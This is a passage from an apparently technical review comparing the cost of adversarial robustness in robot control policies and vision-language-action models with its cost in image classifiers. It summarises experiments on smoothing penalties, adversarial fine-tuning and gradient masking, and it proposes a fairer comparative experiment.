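| Mug and pudding | 42 / 38 | 68 / 62 | 0.134 | 0.119 |
| Soup and cheese | 78 / 66 | 48 / 62 | 0.430 | 0.084 |
| Soup and sauce | 60 / 58 | 30 / 34 | 0.132 | 0.048 |
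| Average of all ten | 67.4 / 66.8 | 58.8 / 60.4 | 0.182 | 0.098 |

On average, set-based training nearly halved the bound and lowered nominal success by 8.6 points. It did not raise success when the camera was shifted, because such small shifts hardly affected the ordinary policies. Reducing how much the commands change may still matter near a person or a fragile object, but these tasks don't measure that.

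Huang and colleagues conclude that set-based training preserves task capability. They count a policy as capable if it succeeds in at least 85 per cent of runs in both conditions. Three set-based policies and one ordinary policy did so. Two other ordinary policies missed the threshold by one run out of 50, and at a threshold of 80 per cent, three policies of each kind would count as capable. For the bowl task, they trained three more set-based policies, chose versions that passed the threshold, and retested them on fresh runs. These versions succeeded in 86 to 88 per cent of runs with the exact camera and 92 to 98 per cent with the shifted one.

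### Vision-language-action models

Newer robots often use vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output commands. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026) cites a result in which the success rate of one such model, OpenVLA, fell from 95 per cent to under 5 per cent when an attack changed pixel values by up to 16/255.

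In the best measurements, robust training lowers performance under normal conditions surprisingly little. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the π0 model on harmful changes to its images, instructions and actions, with worst-case pixel noise of up to 8/255. Its success rate on LIBERO without disturbances fell from 96.0 to 95.5 per cent, while its average success rate under 17 disturbances rose from 62.6 to 76.6 per cent. With random image noise, the rate rose from 51.4 to 93.8 per cent. These tests mostly used random or fixed disturbances, many of them similar in kind to those used in training, so they don't show that the model would withstand an attack designed against it.

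On a physical arm, every model succeeded in all undisturbed runs, so these runs could not reveal small differences in nominal performance. With 25 demonstrations of one task, robust training raised the success rate under disturbance from 37.5 to 92.5 per cent.

Fine-tuning against attacks can also cause little loss of performance on clean images. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), adversarial fine-tuning of OpenVLA's image encoder raised the failure rate on clean images by 1.6 per cent and lowered it by 19.1 and 36.0 per cent under two attacks not used in training. These attacks place a conspicuous patch in the image instead of changing every pixel slightly. Printed patches can also disrupt real robots. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues reused defences learned on other tasks to raise a physical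 arm's success rate against such patches from 20.3 to 45.8 per cent.

Tai says adversarial fine-tuning usually loses more, 5 to 15 per cent of clean accuracy, but gives no source for that range. Tai also proves an upper limit on the sum of capability and robustness, measured as information shared between actions. For OpenVLA, capability can be at most about 26 nats (a unit of information) and robustness at most 39, because the model has only seven outputs with 256 values each. The limit on their sum is about 5,000 nats at a radius of 4/255. A model with perfect capability and perfect robustness would be well within that limit, so the theorem does not imply a trade-off, despite the paper's title.

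Nominal success is a poor guide to which models are robust. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), two models succeeded in 94 and 95 per cent of undisturbed runs but in only 58 and 50 per cent of disturbed ones. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), changes of camera viewpoint, presumably much larger than one degree, cut the average success of six models to 58 per cent. The model with the best nominal score fell to 40 per cent.

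Low nominal success can make such comparisons meaningless. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), OpenVLA succeeded only 10 per cent of the time at picking up a drink can. Attacks with a radius of 8/255 raised its success by 28 to 33 percentage points, apparently by disrupting whatever had been making it fail.

A recovery controller can make a robot more robust without retraining its network. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) adds one that keeps the robot within a set of states it can safely remain in. In simulation, this raised the nominal success rates of two camera-driven policies from 93 to 100 per cent and from 70 to 99 per cent, and both succeeded in more than 86 per cent of runs in cluttered scenes.

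## How does the trade-off in control differ from that in classification?

Robustness seems to reduce performance less in controllers than in classifiers. Published robust models for CIFAR-10 are on average 7.9 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. One of the best training methods for simulated walking robots lowered nominal return by 7 per cent at worst and raised it by 20 per cent at best. These figures come from different networks, tasks and kinds of error, so the difference may not be real. Four features of control could explain a real difference, but the gap could also come from comparing figures on mismatched scales.

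| What is different in control | Expected effect on nominal performance |
|---|---|
| Several actions may be almost equally good, and the policy can take a route where errors matter less | A small loss, unless the task leaves no alternative |
| Later actions can correct an error or make it worse | A small loss in a stable system; in an unstable one, lower sensitivity can reduce both return and robustness |
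| The policy affects which states it meets | A gain or a loss |
| Ordinary training often stops well short of the best policy | A gain where ordinary training did badly, a loss where it did well |
| Return and accuracy have different scales, and so do their input errors | None, but losses can look larger or smaller than they are |

### Room to choose

In control, the second-best action is often nearly as good as the best, whereas in classification any label other than the correct one is wrong. In the linear plants, the loss in performance grew with the square of the change in action, so a small change made almost no difference.

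A controller can also avoid situations that demand precision, whereas a classifier must label whatever image it receives. Suppose a vehicle has to travel 10 m, and halfway along an obstacle sticks out half a metre across the straight line. The shortest path around the corner is 10.05 m long. Leaving 20 cm of clearance lengthens the path to 10.10 m, about half a per cent more, and prevents a position error of 20 cm from causing a collision. In a passage with only 10 cm to spare on either side, however, the vehicle has no safer route.

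In classification too, a small amount of robustness can reduce standard accuracy very little. In the earlier example of overlapping bell curves with one common and one rare class, protecting against errors of 0.1 raises standard error by only 0.05 points, compared with 1.9 points for errors of 0.5.

Li and colleagues make a stronger claim, that optimality and robustness are in principle aligned in most practical control tasks. But they assume that no allowed error changes the best action, just as Yang and colleagues assume that no allowed error changes an image's correct label. So the two theorems give no reason to expect a milder trade-off in control.

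If anything, the condition is easier to defend for images than for control. After leaving out a few duplicate or very noisy images, Yang and colleagues found that the smallest distance between classes was 3 times the usual radius for photographs of house numbers and 36 times for a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Twice the radius would be enough. In control with continuous actions, however, almost any error changes the best action.

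### Feedback and the states a policy meets

A controller's mistake changes the next state it must act on, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image has no effect on the next image. The new state may give the controller a chance to recover or make its task harder. When each linear plant used the gain that minimized its cost function, the same sensor errors pushed the unstable plant almost twice as far from its target as the stable one.

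Zhao and Han (2022) provide evidence from nonlinear systems in *Offline Supervised Learning V.S. Online Direct Policy Optimization*. They trained networks to land a simulated four-rotor drone in two ways. In supervised learning, a numerical solver computes optimal flights and the network learns to copy the solver's actions. In direct policy optimisation, the network flies the drone, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce the cost of the whole flight. Direct policy optimisation requires gradients through the known physics, so it is not reinforcement learning either.

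The supervised network's errors built up quickly on the drone. Its average cost was 1 per cent above the solver's for 4-second flights, 15 per cent above for 8-second flights and 9.6 times the solver's for 16-second flights. Some of this rise may come from the solver finding lower-cost landings when it has more time. On a simulated satellite that had to turn to a target orientation, a supervised network stayed within 1 per cent of the solver's cost over 20 seconds. Feedback therefore doesn't guarantee that a controller's errors stay small.

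The drone example also shows how much it can matter to train a policy on the states it will encounter. For a wider range of starting positions, Zhao and Han built two datasets of equal size. One contained evenly sampled starting states, and the other also included states that the controller was likely to reach in flight. Networks trained on the two datasets had similar errors on held-out examples, around 0.0001. But the network trained on the first had an average cost of 6.45 times the solver's and a worst case of 95 times, while the network trained on the second averaged 2.05 times with a worst case of 12 times.

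Two controllers with the same average error can fly very differently, whereas a classifier's error rate on a test set fully determines its accuracy there. Robust training could therefore reduce performance less or more than it does in classification. It may steer a walking robot away from falls, or it may leave the robot with little but falls to learn from, as probably happened with adversarial training on Hopper.

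When Zhao and Han added random measurement errors to every state variable during test flights, the supervised controller kept its lead over the other method at moderate noise levels but lost it when the noise was large. They attribute this to the noise taking the drone into states far from any in the controller's dataset. The result resembles the trade-off in classifiers, since the method with the better nominal performance did worse under large errors.

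Combining the two methods gave better results on both counts. About nine minutes of direct optimisation, starting from the better supervised network, lowered its average noise-free cost from 2.05 to 1.26 times the solver's. Similar fine-tuning also made the networks much more tolerant of noise. The supervised network's low noise-free cost therefore did not require its fragility. But none of these networks had trained with noise, and random noise is milder than a worst-case attack.

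### When a penalty helps training

Reinforcement learning can stop a long way from the best policy. Zhao and Han also trained a satellite controller with PPO, which had to learn without knowing the physics. With as many practice flights as direct optimisation, PPO's average cost was more than 12 times the solver's. With five times as many, it was still between 42 and 63 per cent higher (the paper gives both figures). A penalty that steadies training could close some of this gap, and nominal return would then rise even if robustness by itself would lower it.

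*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposed nearly the same penalty as the SA penalty, but the motivation was to narrow the search for a policy. The physics of most robots is smooth, so a good policy should usually act similarly in similar states, and training need not consider policies that don't.

Shen and colleagues added the penalty to TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, and trained ten policies on each of four simulated robots. The penalty raised average reward on all four, and results with DDPG were similar. On two of the robots, it mainly improved the worst of the ten runs, while the best were about as good as before, as one would expect if the penalty prevents failed training. However, they tuned the penalty's settings and left the baseline's at their defaults. They also trained for only 500,000 steps, so some of the gain might have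 disappeared with longer training.

Penalising the critic instead of the policy helped too. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* likewise suggests that some earlier smoothing methods performed well because they indirectly made the value function smoother.

Later tests against better-tuned baselines gave mixed results. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared five existing smoothing methods with tuned PPO and SAC (another widely used algorithm) on five tasks. They did not include the method of Shen and colleagues. Smoothing raised the average return in 24 of the 50 comparisons, lowered it in 25 and left it unchanged in one.

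Baseline quality can't fully explain when penalties help. If they mainly made up for poor training, they should help less when the baseline is better. That was true on Ant, where four of the five methods improved on PPO, which scored 1411, but only one improved on SAC, which scored 3656. On Walker, however, two methods improved on PPO's 3510, and all five improved on SAC's 4189.

The timing of the penalty strongly affected return. CATS, the method Ahn and colleagues propose, penalises changes in action between time steps and raises the penalty's weight steadily from zero during training. On Ant with SAC, applying the final weight from the start lowered return by 30 per cent, to 2572. Raising it gradually to the same value gave 4251, 16 per cent above the baseline, though within the margin of error. So most of the loss under the fixed penalty came from how training proceeded rather than from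 smoothness itself. CATS had a higher average return than the baseline in all ten settings, but its tuning rule favoured hyperparameters that caused no clear loss of return.

CATS uses the order of events, which a classifier of separate photographs doesn't have. It also makes the policy less sensitive to sensor errors, although it never compares a state with a perturbed copy. If two states can both lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both of their actions toward the action for that next state, and so toward each other. Ahn and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between such pairs of actions is at most twice the penalty. When they added noise to the next state to widen this effect, the trade-off returned, with both sensitivity and performance falling further.

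*DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) tries to prevent such losses by removing any part of the penalty's gradient that opposes the policy's ordinary gradient. Its policies were smoother than the baseline in all 12 combinations of task and algorithm. With the TD3 algorithm, return rose from 205.5 to 266.4 on a lunar landing task but fell on Hopper and Walker. The safeguard can't rule out such losses because the ordinary gradient comes from the critic's estimate of the return, not the return itself. The other five methods in the study all lowered TD3's return on Hopper and raised it on Walker.

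Robust training also helped classifiers on small sets of handwritten digits, so this benefit is not unique to control. It may matter more in control because reinforcement learning leaves more room for improvement.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may produce more robust networks whatever the task. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, tested this by training the same image classifiers with supervised and reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, the network guesses a label and receives a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Half of the guesses are random. Each task ends after one guess, so there is no feedback loop in which a guess affects the next image.

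The two training methods are also more alike than their names suggest. With this reward, a wrong guess changes nothing and a right guess produces the usual supervised update. On average, the network therefore receives the supervised gradient multiplied by its chance of guessing right:

$$0.05 + 0.5\,\pi(y \mid x)$$

for ten classes, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the true label. Training concentrates on images that the network already labels well.

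The table shows results for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10. PGD and APGD both use the network's gradients, but APGD adapts its steps. The Square attack uses no gradients. In the last column, the attacker created the altered images using the ordinary supervised network and then tested the other networks on them.

| Training | Standard (%) | PGD (%) | APGD (%) | Square (%) | Transferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
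| Supervised | 90.74 | 5.00 | 15.42 | 11.60 | 5.81 |
| Reinforcement | 88.50 | 55.77 | 16.71 | 11.96 | 8.29 |
| Supervised, adversarial | 90.11 | 4.96 | 24.87 | 19.55 | 9.53 |
| Reinforcement, adversarial | 87.63 | 48.63 | 36.27 | 32.41 | 30.88 |

Reinforcement learning alone seems to raise accuracy under PGD by 50 points, but almost all of this gain disappears under the other attacks. The transferred images had the same perturbation radius as the PGD images, so the network's true robust accuracy at that radius is at most 8.29 per cent. Zou and colleagues found that the network's gradients were small and kept changing direction, which made PGD fail without making the network robust. Controllers could have the same problem, so a high return under a single gradient attack is weak evidence that the trade-off is mild.

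Reinforcement learning combined with adversarial training kept an advantage over supervised learning under every attack. Longer training might explain this, since the reinforcement networks trained for 2,000 passes through the data and the supervised ones for 100. Without adversarial training, this took about 300 minutes and 20 minutes, respectively. The experiment can't separate the effect of longer training from that of the reward. The adversarial training was also fairly weak, using single-step attacks of radius 3/255.

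### Two kinds of scale

Similar attack radii don't make classification and control equally difficult. A radius of 8/255 is 3 per cent of a pixel's range, or about 0.13 standard deviations in CIFAR-10, where pixel values have a standard deviation of about a quarter of that range. The radii for walking robots are numerically similar, at 0.05 to 0.15 in normalised units. But an attacker can change 3,072 values in an image and only 11 in Hopper's state. Many pixels also carry overlapping information, while a robot may have only one source for a crucial speed reading.

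Even within one task, the same noise radius can be much larger relative to the starting range of one state variable than to that of another. The largest noise Zhao and Han used on the drone was 0.25 in every state variable. For position, that is 25 cm, and the drone starts up to 40 m from its target along each horizontal axis. For tilt, it is 0.25 radians, or 14 degrees, and the starting tilt is at most 45 degrees.

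Ahn and colleagues instead scale the noise in each reading to that reading's standard deviation while the unpenalised policy runs. On Hopper, noise of up to half a standard deviation cut PPO's return from 2658 to 1343 and CATS's from 3002 to 1743. This scaling makes the readings more comparable, but a steadier reference policy would produce smaller standard deviations and so a milder test.

Outcomes are just as hard to compare, because accuracy runs from 0 to 100 per cent while most returns have no natural limits. Knowing the optimum helps only partly, because the same difference can still be expressed in two ways. On the satellite, the average cost was 0.3 per cent above the solver's for supervised learning and 4.8 per cent above it for direct optimisation. Direct optimisation's cost was therefore 4.5 per cent higher than supervised learning's, or 16 times as far from the optimum. Similarly,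 a drop in accuracy from 99.5 to 93.6 per cent is a loss of 6 per cent or a thirteenfold rise in errors. Comparing the percentage increase in cost with the rise in errors would make control look much better than it is.

### Which claims rest on experiments

In experiments on several simulated robots, some robustness penalties left nominal return about the same or raised it, and much of the loss from worst-case training was avoidable. These results don't show that the best possible robust policy achieves as much return as the best possible ordinary one, because the ordinary policies tested may have been far from optimal.

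Other claims have been proved mathematically. When returns change smoothly with the state, near-ties between actions limit the loss, and in stable linear plants, feedback limits the effect of sensor errors. It is unknown how far either result applies to a walking robot.

The claim that the optimal policy is also robust in most practical tasks depends on the assumption discussed above. The broader claim that robustness reduces performance less in control than in classification depends on whether results from different networks, tasks and radii are comparable.

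### A fair comparison

The cleanest test would score the same network as both a classifier and a controller. If the drone has seven thrust levels, choosing one is a classification problem with seven labels, and a solver can provide the best label for each state. An experimenter could train one network normally and another robustly, then measure each network's accuracy on a fixed set of states and its return in flight.

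The difference between the two scores would also show where any advantage of control comes from. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best possible return from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The total loss of a policy $\pi$ is then exactly

$$J^* - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

where $J^*$ is the best possible return, $J(\pi)$ is the policy's return, and the average is over the states that the policy itself visits. Each term is the cost of one wrong action. If the network makes many mistakes on the fixed states but each costs little, near-ties explain the mild loss. If the average cost per decision is lower in flight than on the fixed states, the policy has steered toward states where errors matter less. The identity also holds under attack, with $a_t$ as the action that the false reading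 produces.

The perturbation should be a fraction of each reading's standard deviation under the solver's controller, so that it doesn't depend on the policies under test. Both outcomes could share a scale on which zero is the best score possible without using the sensor and one is the optimum. The results should be curves of nominal, attacked and verified performance over many radii and penalty weights, because curves can cross, as they did when the drone's measurements became noisy. Each method would also need the same training budget and amount of tuning, as well as several training runs.

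Repeating the experiment with reinforcement learning would test whether penalties merely help training. If a penalty raised the nominal return of the network trained with reinforcement learning but lowered that of the network trained on the solver's labels, the gain would reflect poor training without the penalty rather than robustness with no loss of nominal return.
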